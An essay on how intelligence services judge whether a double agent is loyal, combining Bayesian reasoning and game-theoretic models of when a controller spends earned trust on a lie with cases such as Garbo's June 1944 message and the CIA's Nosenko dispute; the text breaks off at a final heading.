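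A controller who needs only one lie gives the other side few or no chances to catch him, unlike a frequent liar. The bound applies to the average report, but the controller will choose to lie in the report on which the other side will stake the most. A source whose reports are false only 0.03% of the time can therefore do far more harm than a careless one who is wrong about food prices every week.

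Random checks can still deter the decisive lie, provided the decisive report is among those that might be checked. A service might verify one in four important reports before acting on them, without letting anyone know which. A controller who lied in one of these reports would run a 25% risk of losing both the deception and the agent. MI5 was careful even when the risk of contradiction was far vaguer. Since most of the harm comes from a few reports, the service gains by checking important reports more often than trivial ones.

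Some reports can't be included in a pool for random checking. Nobody can confirm a report that an attack will come in the north before the attack happens, and the controller knows this as well as the service does. Checking other reports at random doesn't make it any riskier for him to falsify that one.

### Where the starting belief comes from

The worked example began with an 80% chance of loyalty, and the results depend on that figure as much as on the record. With a matching controller, they depend only on that figure. Officers have to base their prior on what they know of similar cases, and how a case began is an important part of what makes it similar. Begoum writes that the way a double-agent case starts deeply affects the rest of the case. Officers can draw two very different answers from the CIA's own history about how many such sources turn out to be genuine.

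In June 1987 Florentino Aspillaga, a Cuban intelligence officer, defected to the Americans in Vienna. James Olson, a former head of CIA counterintelligence, recalled in an interview with The Namibian that Aspillaga told him Cuba had run 38 double agents against the CIA. Olson concluded that Cuban intelligence had controlled every agent the CIA thought it had recruited on the island. *Castro's Secrets* (Coffey, 2012), a review of former US intelligence officer Brian Latell's book of the same name, puts the number at more than four dozen. The Cubans had caught and turned those agents, and had also sent dangles, people who posed as potential recruits for the CIA. Within weeks of the defection, Cuban television was showing a series featuring some of the double agents, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Duped CIA, ‘Double Agents’ Claim*.

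The evidence on East Germany is similar. The Washington Free Beacon's *CIA Fooled by Massive Cold War Double-Agent Failure* summarizes a journal article by Benjamin Fischer, a former CIA chief historian, who found that all the agency's recruits there had worked for the Stasi, the East German security ministry. Markus Wolf, who ran East Germany's foreign espionage, wrote in his memoirs that by the late 1980s every CIA agent he knew of there had either worked for him from the start or switched to his side. Two Stasi officers said much the same in 2009.

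Some of these witnesses had reasons to exaggerate. Wolf was writing about his own success, the Cuban government wanted to embarrass an enemy, and Fischer had sued the CIA over his treatment there. The counts for Cuba also differ. But Olson and the former CIA director Robert Gates support the same account, though the CIA had reason to deny it. Gates said that double agents had duped the agency in both countries. It seems safe to conclude that nearly all the agents were under control, though it is hard to establish that all of them were.

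An officer who had known this would have started with perhaps a 5% chance that a Cuban source was loyal, not 80%. Twenty confirmed reports out of 20 would then raise the chance to only 36%, even with a stingy controller. The source would need about 44 confirmed reports without a failure to reach 90%, and with a matching controller no number would be enough.

In other cases, the CIA refused to believe its sources. James Angleton, its chief of counterintelligence until 1974, came to believe that almost any Soviet volunteer or defector was probably a provocation. Orleans (2025) writes in *Beautiful in Another Context*, a study in the CIA's journal, that Angleton also thought the KGB was nearly omnipotent and had a highly placed agent inside the CIA. In July 1971 Burton Gerber, a CIA case officer, reviewed the sources and volunteers Angleton had condemned and found that most had probably been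 genuine, a finding Orleans considers correct.

"Most" could mean 55% or 95%, and Gerber, like Angleton, had to judge from incomplete evidence. Even so, his finding is striking because it describes the cases that had looked worst to the agency's chief skeptic. If Angleton's suspicions had any value, the volunteers he did not condemn must have been genuine even more often. Starting from a prior of 90%, belief in loyalty is only 62% after a perfect record of 20 reports against a generous controller.

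Nearly all the agents the CIA accepted in Cuba and East Germany were false, whereas most of the people Gerber looked at, whom counterintelligence chief Angleton had rejected, were probably real. The Cuban deception began in the early 1960s, so for more than a decade the agency trusted controlled Cubans while Angleton turned away genuine volunteers. A single prior for every source from a communist country would have been badly wrong for some of them. The share of false agents depended on which service was on the other side, how closely it could watch its own citizens, and whether the source had volunteered or the CIA had approached him.

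Past cases are also an unreliable guide because they must first be sorted into true and false agents. The Cuban agents counted as successes until Aspillaga defected, so a base rate calculated from the agency's own files in 1986 would have made Cuba look like an excellent place to recruit. Some cases are never settled. In 1995, according to Washington Free Beacon, the CIA acknowledged that over eight years it had issued 35 reports based on known double agents and another 60 based on sources it only suspected. The agency pointed out in its defense that even controlled agents had supplied some good intelligence, but competent controllers would have made sure that they did.

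Gerber's study gained influence after Angleton left, and it made the CIA's Soviet division readier to deal with volunteers. It also produced a rule of thumb about whom the KGB would never use as a dangle, which the KGB later exploited. Orleans quotes Paul Redmond, another former chief of counterintelligence, who thought the reaction against Angleton went much too far. Officers refused to believe that the opposition might control their agents, particularly when promotions were involved. Their prior that a source was genuine had moved from near zero to near 100%. At either extreme, checking reports is nearly pointless because no realistic record will change anyone's mind.

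In 1987 the CIA began developing the Agent Validation System, a formal procedure for testing whether its sources were under hostile control, and introduced it in 1991. Corroborating a source's reports is only one of six traditional methods that Orleans lists for such tests. Officers can also set him specific tasks, collect intelligence about him, give him a polygraph test, put him under surveillance, or recruit someone inside the service that may be running him. Each method can yield its own likelihood ratio, and a controller who has made sure the reports check out may not have prepared for the other tests. Recruiting inside the opposing service is especially valuable because it can replace a guess about the base rate with knowledge of particular cases. For Cuba, a defector supplied that knowledge in a single conversation, after more than two decades of checking reports had failed to provide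 it.

Orleans adds that a service has to keep repeating the assessment, because it can't know what has happened to a source since he last passed. The other side may have caught and turned him, as Havana did with Cuban agents. Suppose an officer is 98% sure of a source and estimates a 1% chance each month that he will be caught and turned. If a controller would keep a turned source's reports just as accurate, the officer should be only about 77% sure two years later, even if every report in between has checked out.

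## When a controller spends the credibility it has built

A controller who keeps his agent accurate gives the other side true information every week and mostly gets trust in return. If he wants to deceive them, he must eventually send a false report, and he has to choose when to send it because he may lose the agent as a result.

In *The Rational Timing of Surprise*, the political scientist Robert Axelrod (1979) groups double agents with cracked codes, spies and new weapons, because a government can rarely use any of them to surprise an enemy without risking the enemy discovering it. The government must choose between using such a resource now and saving it for something more important.

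Axelrod illustrates the choice with a die. His figures fit a game in which the player pays $3.50 for each roll and can stop after any of them, collecting $3 for each spot showing. Always stopping after one roll earns $7 on average. Waiting for a three or better raises the average to $8.25, the highest possible. Holding out for a six loses $3 on average, because the rolls cost more than the six pays.

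### The threshold

The same reasoning applies to a double agent. Suppose, as a simplification, that in each period the controller sees how much he could gain from a lie, and that this gain is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. He can lie only once, because the lie exposes the agent. If he waits, the agent survives to the next period with probability *d*.

Call the value of waiting *t*. The controller should lie when the stakes are above *t* and have the agent tell the truth when they are below it. If the agent survives to the next period, the stakes will be above *t* with probability 1 − *t*, and will then average (1 + *t*)/2. Otherwise the controller waits again, which is worth *t*. A surviving agent is therefore worth (1 − *t*)(1 + *t*)/2 + *t*², or (1 + *t*²)/2. Waiting is worth that amount multiplied by the chance that the agent survives:

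*t = d(1 + t²)/2*

| Chance the agent survives each period | Stakes above which the controller lies | Average number of truthful periods | Chance of losing the agent before the lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.27 | 0.3 | 15% |
| 90% | 0.63 | 1.4 | 14% |
| 99% | 0.87 | 6.2 | 6% |
| 99.9% | 0.96 | 21.4 | 2% |

An agent who is less likely to be caught reports truthfully for longer, because his controller can wait for a better opportunity to deceive. A controller who is confident that nobody will catch his agent would therefore produce a long run of true reports, which the receiving service might take as a sign of loyalty.

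In *Timing of cyber conflict*, Axelrod and Iliev (2014) adapted the model to secret flaws in an enemy's computers and allowed the attacker to use the same flaw more than once. They call the chance that a resource survives if left unused its persistence, and the chance that it survives being used its stealth. Greater persistence gives the owner more reason to wait for higher stakes, while greater stealth gives him more reason to act sooner. In one of their examples, the stakes run from 1 to 6, like the die, and an unused resource has an 80% chance of lasting another year. If it has only a 10% chance of surviving use, the owner should wait for stakes of 3 or more. If that chance is 70%, he should use it at every opportunity. A controller whose lies are hard to detect therefore has less reason to save them up.

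The best time to use the resource also depends on how much the stakes vary. Axelrod and Iliev find that the owner should use it as soon and as often as he can if the stakes never vary, but should be more patient if a few events matter far more than the rest, as in international affairs. Axelrod notes that important events are further apart in peacetime than in war, so if the risk of losing an agent is constant per year, the controller is more likely to lose the agent while waiting for the next event. The controller may then do better to use the agent on something smaller, such as influencing what the other side spends on defense. The Americans attempted this by steering Soviet chemists toward a nerve gas that the Americans believed would never work.

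These results assume that the controller knows roughly how often large stakes arise and that his own choices do not affect them. Axelrod adds that a simple threshold may no longer be the best rule if the present situation affects what is likely to happen next. For example, a controller who sees an invasion fleet assembling knows that a much bigger opportunity is weeks away, and might pass up a chance he would have taken in a quiet year. An agent's value also depends on the subject. Axelrod points out that a resource suited to tank operations is worth little in a battle fought mainly in the air.

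### An opponent who expects a lie

So far the enemy has believed whatever the agent reported. In the economist Joel Sobel's model of credibility, the receiver also reasons about the sender. The sender knows the facts and his own motives. The receiver knows neither, but finds out afterwards whether each message was true.

True messages can build trust in this model only because some enemies would already have lied. *An Experiment on Deception, Reputation and Trust* (Ettinger and Jehiel, 2016) illustrates this with a twenty-period game based on Sobel's. In each period the sender reports whether a hidden number is 0 or 1, and the receiver picks a point between them based on how much he believes the message. A hostile sender gains when the receiver's choice is far from the truth. The fifth period counts five times as much as any other, and everyone knows this. One sender in five is a machine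 that always tells the truth.

If every hostile sender told the truth four times and then lied, the receiver would learn nothing from four true messages about who had sent them. The receiver would still think there was an 80% chance of a lie in the fifth period and would mostly bet against the message, so the lie would earn only 0.2 points. A sender who instead surprised the receiver with a lie in the first period would earn 3 points over the same five periods, even though the receiver would never trust him again.

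In equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing strategy, hostile senders therefore tell their first lies at different times. About 48% lie in the first period, and others first lie in each of the next three. The remaining 15% or so all lie in the fifth. The receiver's belief that he is dealing with a truthful machine starts at 20% and rises with each true message, to 32%, 46%, 58% and finally 62%. He has good reason to trust the sender more, but the message in the fifth period, the most important one, still has a 38% chance of being false.

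Doubling the weight of the fifth period only raises the share of hostile senders who wait for it from about 15% to 18%. The share can't exceed 25%, because above that the receiver would think the message more likely false than true and bet against it. Even a receiver who reasons perfectly is sometimes deceived. *Lying and deception in games*, a later paper by Sobel, makes the general point that a receiver with accurate beliefs can be deceived unless they ignore the messages.

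The players, mostly students in Paris, were less careful than this. Ettinger and Jehiel found that 27.5% of the human senders told the truth four times and then lied, almost twice the predicted share. These senders earned 362 points over the first five periods, compared with 297 for those who lied earlier, although the tactic should have earned no more than any other.

It worked because most receivers trusted a clean record too much. Among those who had seen four true messages, 59% followed the sender more and more closely through the fifth period. Another 24% also grew more trusting at first but became cautious when the stakes rose. Over the five periods, the trusting group averaged 627 points and the cautious group 701. A receiver who ignored every message and always picked the midpoint would have been guaranteed 675, more than the trusting group averaged.

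Ettinger and Jehiel think about three-quarters of the players reasoned coarsely. The receivers knew that human senders lied about half the time overall, and many seem to have assumed that they lied half the time in every period. After four true messages, someone who assumes this will be 80% sure that the sender is a machine and will expect the fifth message to be true with 90% probability. The mistake is applying an average rate of lying to the one period in which a liar has most to gain. An intelligence officer makes the same mistake if he treats a source's overall accuracy as the chance that the source's next report is true.

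The players learned to be more careful when the experimenters told receivers that the human senders' interests were opposed to theirs. Waiting to lie earned 386 points in the first two rounds but 285 in the last three. When the game ended immediately after the fifth period, only 5% of senders used the tactic, although in theory removing the later periods should have made no difference. Ettinger and Jehiel say they have no good explanation for this, so the experiment is better evidence that people trust clean records too much than that liars will wait for the right moment.

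### Lies that can pass for mistakes

In these games an honest sender never makes a mistake, so a single lie exposes a hostile sender. But real sources misjudge and repeat rumors. In 1992 the economists Roland Bénabou and Guy Laroque extended Sobel's model to senders whose information is unreliable, such as company insiders and financial gurus. They showed that a dishonest sender could manipulate a market repeatedly without ever being fully found out, because the public could not tell a lie from an honest error.

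In the earlier calculations, twenty correct reports from the stingy controller's agent raised the odds that the agent was loyal from 4 to 1 to about 42 to 1. Suppose the agent now sends a false report at a decisive moment. A loyal source would be wrong 10% of the time, while this controller's agent would always be wrong, so the odds fall back to about 4 to 1, or roughly an 80% chance of loyalty. The lie cancels the trust gained from the twenty true reports, but the other side still thinks the agent is probably honest, so the controller can start again.

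The Bénabou and Laroque result depends on honest senders being wrong fairly often. If they were right 99.9% of the time, a single false report would damage a sender's credibility almost as much as it does in Sobel's game. The result also depends on the receiver being unable to find out why a report was wrong. An officer who finds out that the agent never visited the port he described has much stronger evidence of bad faith than one who knows only that the description was inaccurate.

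*Dynamic Deception* (Anderson and Smith, 2013) studies a related problem in which one side has secret information and the other sees its actions only imperfectly. In one example, an attacker is preparing to invade at one of two places. The ground at one suits him better, but the more he prepares there, the more the defender learns. GCER (2013), a research center at Georgetown University, calls this the "use it and lose it" property of information. If the defender could see the preparations perfectly, a very patient attacker would have to prepare as though he had no preference, and he would gain nothing from his secret. When the defender sees them imperfectly, the attacker can favor the better place a little at a time.

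Anderson and Smith also calculate that if nothing exposes the secret from outside and the informed side discounts future gains at 10% a year, it can expect to take about 15 years to collect 99% of the secret's value. The gains come more slowly over time. The model assumes that whatever one side gains the other loses, and that the uninformed side cannot learn from its own results. It also contains no honest type for a liar to imitate, so it does not describe how a double agent earns trust. But it does help explain why a controller might use his agent for many small deceptions instead of waiting to tell one large lie.

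Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) model the opposite side of the problem, in which a spy has secret information about a target who knows the spy is an enemy. The spy waits to use the information to appear ignorant, and the target begins to act more openly.

### Garbo's message of June 9, 1944

The agent Garbo had impressed the Germans with a true but late warning of the Normandy landings. Three days later, shortly after midnight on June 9, he began sending them his most famous false report in a wireless transmission that lasted about two hours. He said he had consulted his best agents, all of whom MI5 had invented, and he listed the formations still in southeast England. Many belonged to a largely fictitious army group under General George Patton. He pointed out that none of these troops had yet landed in France. He concluded that the Normandy attack was a diversion to draw away the German reserves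 before a second landing, probably around Calais, and he asked his controllers in Madrid to send his report to the high command at once.

The message broke Masterman's rule that an agent should supply facts and let the Germans draw their own conclusions. A low-ranking spy who explained Allied strategy in his first month would have sounded absurd. But by June 1944 the Germans regarded Garbo as the head of a large network with an excellent record, so MI5 could use that standing to have him state the conclusion himself.

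The report reached Hitler's headquarters that evening. An intelligence officer there underlined the passage about a diversion and noted that it confirmed the view the staff already held. On the morning of June 10 the Germans halted the 1st SS Panzer Division, a strong armored unit that had been about to leave Belgium for Normandy, and put their forces around Calais on alert. After the war Field Marshal Wilhelm Keitel, the head of the high command, saw the message and said he was 99% certain it had caused the change of plan.

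Historians disagree about how much weight to give Keitel's account. The timing and the marks on the document support it, but he was a prisoner reconstructing one decision among hundreds, and his questioners had just shown him the message. German headquarters had other warnings of a second landing that day, including one based on signals to the Belgian resistance. The Germans had also expected an attack near Calais for years, since the crossing is shortest there and the route to Germany most direct. Many of the infantry divisions in the area had little transport and could not easily have moved to Normandy anyway.

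The message probably helped keep one armored division out of Normandy for about a week, when that mattered a great deal. It is much harder to credit Garbo alone with the Germans' decision to leave large forces near Calais into July. They could expect a second landing only because they overestimated how many divisions the Allies had in Britain, and the British had been feeding that belief for months through several agents, dummy equipment and false radio traffic. The staff officer's note suggests that a source needs less credibility when its lie fits what the reader already believes.

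The timing fits Axelrod's model well, since few occasions in the war could have been more important. Garbo's conduct before June 9 fits less well, because he had been reporting the nonexistent troops since the winter. The lie did not destroy him, either. When no second landing came, he could explain that the Allies had cancelled it because they had done so well in Normandy, and at the end of July the Germans told him that he had won the Iron Cross.

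A model in which lies can pass for errors therefore describes Garbo better than one in which he could lie only once. He had reported an intention, and commanders can change their plans. The Germans could not check what Allied commanders had planned in early June, so even after the event they could not show that he had been wrong. A controller who wants to keep his agent will prefer lies of this kind.

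Garbo is only one case, though, and he is famous because the deception worked. There are far fewer accounts of controllers who waited too long or whose large lie the enemy ignored. The decrypts also made Garbo's controllers unusually well informed, which brought them closer to the players in the models.

### What a record at low stakes is worth

If a controller follows a threshold, his agent tells the truth whenever the stakes are below it, as a loyal source would, apart from honest errors. In the illustration with a 99% chance of survival, a thousand true reports at stakes below 0.87 would not change the odds that the source is loyal. A single true report at stakes of 0.95 would show that this controller was not directing the source, since he would have lied. The receiving service rarely knows the threshold, but it can ask what was the most important matter on which the source could have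 deceived it and did not. The answer is much better evidence of loyalty than the total number of correct reports.

The stakes here are what the controller could have gained by lying at that moment, which may be little even when the subject is important. Garbo's warning in the early hours of June 6 was about the largest landing in history, but by then a lie would have gained the Allies little more than silence would have.

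A record earned on small matters is thus weakest as evidence when the stakes are highest. Axelrod suggests that leaders may tend to become overconfident in their predictions of an opponent then. He also argues that better technology for observing an opponent can increase the potential for surprise. This could happen, for example, because a service that can check more reports gives a controller more chances to send true ones that it can verify.

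The sociologist Erving Goffman wrote that when the stakes are high enough, it can seem that nothing should be trusted. Axelrod replies that even then something has to be trusted. A general deciding where to send his reserves can't wait for a source beyond suspicion, but he can sometimes avoid staking everything on one report. Axelrod observes that a treaty can divide a withdrawal into stages of similar importance, so that neither side ever has much to gain from a sudden breach. Similarly, a general who moves his reserves in steps, checking what he can between them, reduces what any one lie can achieve.

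Many controllers never reach the moment the models describe. *Le Bureau des Légendes* (Galiani and Mettola La Giglia, 2026) models an agent whom two rival agencies have each coerced into service. He lasts only while both agencies believe he is worth keeping. In the model the arrangement always collapses, partly because the organization he is betraying learns from how hard he works and from leaks it can trace to him. This result depends on both the coercion and a fixed end to the game, so it may not apply to a willing agent such as Garbo.

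The controller may also have lost the other side's trust without knowing it. Ettinger and Jehiel recount how German counterintelligence captured radio operators of the Red Orchestra, a Soviet spy network in western Europe, and kept their radios transmitting. The Germans sent Moscow accurate and important information, apparently to prepare for a deception at a key moment. But Leopold Trepper, the network's captured leader, was only pretending to cooperate and warned Moscow that the Germans controlled the transmitters. After that, the Germans were giving away true information to an enemy that knew why they were sending it.

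Other controllers mainly want to learn about the hostile service, which is the usual purpose of such cases, according to Begoum's essay for the CIA. They may judge that no single deception is worth the risk of losing the agent.

Even a controller who plans to deceive can wait too long, because he seldom knows how many opportunities remain. Masterman thought MI5 had sometimes waited too long. By May 1945 MI5 had no German command left to deceive, so any trust its agents still had was useless.

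## Whether costly truths are better proof

MI5's double agents told the Germans about food prices in Britain and described airfields that German aircraft had already photographed. A German officer who counted such reports would have found a long run of accurate ones. If he had also considered how little they had harmed Britain, he might have doubted the agents.

The main reply to the chickenfeed argument is to judge a source by how much his reports have harmed the suspected controller. A loyal source inside a hostile service reports whatever he knows, and some of it will badly hurt that service. A controller chooses what his agent may pass on and will usually hold back what he most wants to keep secret. A loyal source is therefore more likely than a controlled one to report a damaging truth, though both may be equally likely to report a trivial one.

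Suppose that 30% of genuine volunteers from a hostile office would know of a spy still at work and name him, but only 1% of controlled volunteers would. Naming such a spy then multiplies the odds of loyalty by 30. In the earlier calculations, each verified report that did the hostile office little harm multiplied the odds by 1.125 if the alternative was a stingy controller, so the service would need about 29 of them to raise the odds as much. If the alternative was a matching controller, no number of such reports would be enough.

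This conclusion depends on the 1%, so a service that uses the test has to know how rarely its adversary would give up a real secret to make an agent credible. There is some evidence about this for the KGB.

### What the KGB would not release

Orleans writes that by the 1980s the KGB apparently had a strict rule against sharing certain kinds of information with the CIA in double-agent operations. Officers also feared that a superior might later decide they had passed something too sensitive and punish them. Ames, the KGB's agent inside the CIA, said after his arrest that nobody in the Soviet military would sign the release of even a worthless document to the West, for fear of facing "some Stalinlike tribunal" and a firing squad a few months later.

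This fear makes the cost test stronger than Soviet interests alone would. The officer who signed a release took the risk himself, while his service got most of the benefit if the deception succeeded. He therefore had reason to refuse even when the release would have helped Moscow on balance.

The KGB was also reluctant to use its own staff officers as false volunteers, because an officer who really defected could tell the CIA about the service's inner workings. The officers it did send usually claimed only occasional access to anything the CIA badly wanted.

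Ames was talking about the military, though, and Orleans about the 1980s. Testimony from twenty years earlier points partly the other way. Michał Goleniewski, a Polish intelligence officer who had also worked for the KGB, defected to the Americans in January 1961. He told them that the KGB built up its deception channels with true information that was unimportant or already known to the other side, but that in extreme cases it would sacrifice some of its own agents.

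Some CIA officers believed that the KGB let Heinz Felfe, a Soviet spy who rose high in West German counterintelligence, uncover a considerable number of productive Soviet operations in Germany so that his superiors would promote him. *The Monster Plot* (1976), a CIA study led by the retired officer John Hart, describes this theory. Hart's team thought there was some substance to it, though people still disagreed about how valuable the operations had been.

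The two sets of evidence are compatible if the rules restrained officers who would have to answer for a release, but their leaders could suspend those rules for an important enough purpose. The KGB did eventually send a staff officer, Zhomov, as a dangle. A figure like 1% may therefore be reasonable for an ordinary operation but much too low for one the head of the service badly wants.

### The Nosenko case

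The CIA argued for more than a decade about whether the cost test could clear the KGB officer Yuri Nosenko. Richards Heuer, a CIA officer who had worked on related cases at the time, later used the dispute to compare ways of detecting deception. His study, *Nosenko: Five Paths to Judgment*, first appeared in the CIA's classified journal in 1987, and Clark reproduces it in *The Fallacies of Howard J. Osborn and Richards J. Heuer, et al*.

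In June 1962 Nosenko was in Geneva as security officer to a Soviet disarmament delegation. He belonged to the Second Chief Directorate, the KGB's internal counterintelligence branch, which worked against foreigners in the Soviet Union. He offered the CIA two secrets for 2,000 Swiss francs, saying he had to replace 900 francs of official money that a woman had stolen from him. Both secrets proved true. The KGB had recruited an American sergeant at the Moscow embassy, and a Soviet official whom the CIA thought it had recruited was really working for the KGB. Within days Tennent Bagley, the CIA officer in charge of the meetings, joined in a cable telling headquarters that Nosenko had conclusively proved his bona fides.

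Bagley flew to Washington, where Angleton, the CIA's counterintelligence chief, gave him the debriefings of Anatoliy Golitsyn. Golitsyn was a KGB officer who had defected six months earlier and was warning the CIA about a vast Soviet deception program. After a weekend reading the debriefings, Bagley believed the KGB had sent Nosenko.

Nosenko returned to Geneva in January 1964 and asked to defect immediately, although in 1962 he had said that he had a family in Moscow and no wish to leave. He also said he had handled the KGB's file on Lee Harvey Oswald, who had lived in the Soviet Union and had killed President Kennedy two months before. He said the KGB had nothing to do with Oswald or the murder. The CIA brought him to the United States in February. In April it locked him up, beginning a detention of more than three years, and started hostile interrogations. It later moved him to a specially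 built confinement unit at Camp Peary, its training base in Virginia. He admitted to some self-serving lies but never to working for the KGB in the West.

In 1967 Richard Helms, the CIA's director, transferred Nosenko's case to the agency's Office of Security. Bruce Solie, an officer there, questioned him in a friendly way for nine months and concluded in October 1968 that he was genuine. Helms accepted this, and in March 1969 the CIA hired Nosenko as a consultant. Helms gave Solie a medal for rehabilitating Nosenko, about four years after giving Bagley one for exposing him.

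### The case that the KGB sent him

Bagley's 835-page report from 1967 describes hundreds of gaps and contradictions in Nosenko's story, but its best argument is about what the KGB had to protect.

The KGB had already placed Kim Philby and George Blake in British intelligence and Felfe in West German intelligence. The CIA had lost its two best sources in Soviet military intelligence, Pyotr Popov in 1959 and Oleg Penkovsky in 1962, and could not be sure why. If the KGB had an equally good agent inside the CIA, as Golitsyn's warnings suggested, keeping him safe would matter more than almost anything Nosenko gave away. Nosenko then reported on many of the same subjects as Golitsyn, in ways that seemed to steer investigators away from Golitsyn's leads. He also had a reassuring explanation for the loss of Popov. He said that KGB men following an American from the embassy in Moscow had intercepted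 a letter the American mailed to Popov.

Nosenko's own conduct made the suspicion worse. In 1964 he hurried the CIA into accepting him by saying that Moscow had cabled him to come home, but he later admitted there was no cable. He also lied about his decorations. He said he had been deputy chief of a KGB section but could not describe the duties his interrogators expected a deputy chief to have. His account of how the KGB had treated Oswald did not fit what the CIA believed about KGB procedure. He knew Oswald's file, and he had offered himself to the Americans just when they most wanted to talk to someone who did.

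On this view, the KGB lost little by giving up the secrets Nosenko brought. Bagley and his colleagues argued that his leads pointed to spies who had lost their access, who had never mattered much, or whom Golitsyn's defection had already put in danger. They said other leads were impossible to confirm. If the theory about Felfe was right, the KGB had sacrificed more than this before.

Heuer, who eventually took the opposite view, thought it would have been irresponsible not to consider this possibility seriously. But several of the points had innocent explanations. According to the CIA's *The Monster Plot*, the interrogators wrongly took the Russian word *zamestitel* to mean the second in command, when a Soviet office might have half a dozen people with that title, who were closer to assistants. Golitsyn himself had said in 1962 that surveillance in Moscow had led the KGB to Popov. He gave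 a different account only in 1964, after the CIA had let him read its files on the case. The cable story was a lie, but a genuine defector also had a motive to tell it, since Bagley kept pressing him to stay in Geneva and spy from there.

### Counting what he cost

Heuer found five approaches in the dispute over Nosenko. Bagley relied mainly on motive, asking what the KGB might hope to gain by deceiving the CIA. The interrogators looked for anomalies and inconsistencies in what Nosenko told them. Some officers applied a litmus test, comparing his statements with those of a source they already trusted, usually Golitsyn. Solie relied mainly on what Heuer calls cost accounting, which compares what the adversary has lost with what it could gain from a deception. The fifth approach, which hardly anyone tried deliberately, was the predictive test, in which an officer works out what should happen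 if the deception is real and then waits to see whether it does.

People tended to prefer the approach that suited their job. The CIA's reports officers worked with the information itself and usually considered how much its disclosure harmed the other side, while the operations officers, who handled the people, noticed odd circumstances. The approach they chose then affected what evidence they collected. Bagley's side interrogated Nosenko to find more contradictions, and Solie debriefed him to get more information.

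Heuer argues that cost accounting can prove only the absence of deception. Information that seriously harms the other side may clear a source, but a lack of it does not prove that he is controlled, because genuine defectors may know little. That is nearly right. In the example above, 70% of genuine volunteers and 99% of controlled ones name no active spy. Failing to name one is therefore very weak evidence that a volunteer is controlled, lowering the probability that he is genuine from 80% to about 74%.

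Solie's side could point out that Nosenko identified or gave leads to some 238 Americans and about 200 other foreigners in whom the KGB had taken an interest, and that he supplied information on about 2,000 KGB staff officers. These totals exaggerate the damage to the KGB. It had merely looked at many of these people, and Nosenko himself said that it counted some of its "recruitments" mainly to improve its year-end figures. A better measure is what the FBI gained from Solie's questioning. It opened at least nine new counterintelligence cases and learned important new things about old ones.

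Leonard McCoy, an officer in the CIA's Soviet division, had cited the damage to Soviet intelligence as evidence of Nosenko's good faith well before Solie did. In a 31-page dissent written late in 1965, he claimed that Nosenko had done more harm to Soviet intelligence than all other KGB defectors together. The list then contained 170 past, present or prospective agents. McCoy could find evidence for only about 15 of them that the KGB had certainly known they were in danger. He asked his colleagues to imagine that the 170 were American agents in the Soviet Union and to consider how many the CIA would betray to build up a false defector. He doubted that it would give up more than half a dozen.

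The two sides argued most concretely about the microphones in the American embassy in Moscow. In 1962 Golitsyn told the CIA in general terms that the building contained some. The State Department did nothing, partly because he could not say where they were. Nosenko named the offices, described where the microphones were in them, and knew which conversations the KGB had overheard, so the department agreed to tear out walls. Starting in April 1964, the month the CIA locked Nosenko up, searchers found 52 microphones, covering many of the most important offices. Heuer says 47 were still active, although the released text of Hart's study appears to give 42.

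Bagley argued that the KGB gave away nothing when Nosenko revealed the microphones, because Golitsyn had already reported them. Whether this was a sacrifice depends on what the KGB believed about the microphones when Nosenko spoke. After Golitsyn defected in December 1961, the KGB could reasonably have expected the Americans to search the building soon, and it might have assumed the microphones were lost. But no search came, and by early 1964 the KGB had been listening for two more years. Each month made it less likely that Golitsyn's information would lead anyone to the microphones. If the KGB sent Nosenko, it gave up a working system that it had increasing reason to think would last.

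The loss may still have been smaller than one would expect from 52 microphones, because embassy staff who had heard Golitsyn's warning might already have been careful about what they said indoors. However, McCoy pointed out that other friendly embassies in Moscow could use the discovery to search their own buildings for microphones. The total loss is hard to measure, but it seems too large for ordinary feed material.

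### When every secret proves a larger plot

Nosenko's critics had a reply to all such evidence. If he reported a KGB operation that the CIA already knew about, the KGB had lost nothing. If he reported one that the CIA did not know about, it did not count because nobody could confirm it. And if investigators did confirm something valuable, the critics believed, in Heuer's words, that it "measured only the magnitude of the deception to come".

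That last step has some basis. A service with more to gain will sacrifice more, so an observer who learns that the sacrifice was large should give less weight to modest aims and more to grand ones. But he should also become less confident that there is a deception at all.

Suppose an officer is 80% sure that the KGB sent a defector. He splits those 80 points among the KGB's possible aims, giving 60 to modest ones, such as learning how the CIA treats defectors, 15 to protecting a useful spy, and 5 to protecting one at the very top of the CIA. The defector then reveals secrets so damaging that only the last aim could justify giving them up. This eliminates the 75 points for the lesser aims, leaving 5 for the possibility that the KGB sent him and 20 for the possibility that he is genuine. If a genuine defector would have been just as likely to reveal the secrets as one sent to protect the top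 spy, the officer should now be 80% sure that the man is genuine.

Those who believed most firmly in the plot moved all 80 points to the largest aim. As the KGB's apparent sacrifices grew, these believers looked for its agent higher and higher in the CIA. At various times, some of them suspected the head of the Soviet division, the director of the CIA, and Angleton, who was chief of the Counterintelligence Staff.

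Poor information also counted against Nosenko. In March 1964 the Soviet division told Helms that Nosenko had produced so little intelligence on Soviet affairs outside counterintelligence that this alone cast doubt on him. McCoy replied that KGB officers hardly ever had such intelligence and that Golitsyn had brought none. If meager information makes an officer more suspicious of a source, rich information cannot also do so. The same rule prevents a service from counting both a clean record and a flawed one against a source.

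The method behind this was called mirror reading, though Hart's team could not find a definition of it in the thousands of pages Bagley and his staff had left behind. Under this method, if Nosenko said that the KGB had failed to recruit any Americans at the embassy during some period, this meant that it had succeeded. If another source agreed with him, the KGB must control that source too. About a dozen sources fell under suspicion in this way. No report could weaken the belief that the KGB controlled Nosenko, because those who held it already had a way to reinterpret any report that did not fit.

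A remedy would have been Heuer's predictive test, in which analysts write down beforehand what a theory implies. The theory that Nosenko was a KGB plant implied that he would probably break under interrogation, that a determined search would find the spy inside the CIA, and that his most promising leads would come to nothing. He did not break, nobody found the spy, and although some leads came to nothing, a significant number led to valuable KGB agents. None of these results was decisive, since a well-trained agent may hold out and a good spy may escape a search. But the theory's supporters had not recorded these implications as predictions, so they did not have to explain why the predictions failed.

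Heuer believed in the plot in 1965. He began to doubt it when events did not turn out as the theory implied, and he rejected it when he decided that the supposedly controlled sources had together provided information too valuable for the KGB to have given away. A former chief of the Soviet division's counterintelligence group told Heuer that he had begun to change his mind in a similar way, after learning that a senior East European officer had been giving the CIA very important Warsaw Pact documents for years. The former chief could imagine the KGB giving up counterintelligence leads, but not military secrets on that scale.

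Adding up the costs like this is a strong argument against the idea that the KGB controlled all of these sources, but a weaker one against the idea that it controlled Nosenko alone. Heuer says that almost everyone on both sides thought the case against Nosenko would be hard to sustain without the larger plot, presumably because the plot supplied the motive. That difficulty doesn't show that the case was false, and Bagley was still trying to reopen it in 1981. Another CIA officer, Jack Fieldhouse, then answered him point by point.

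### The damage

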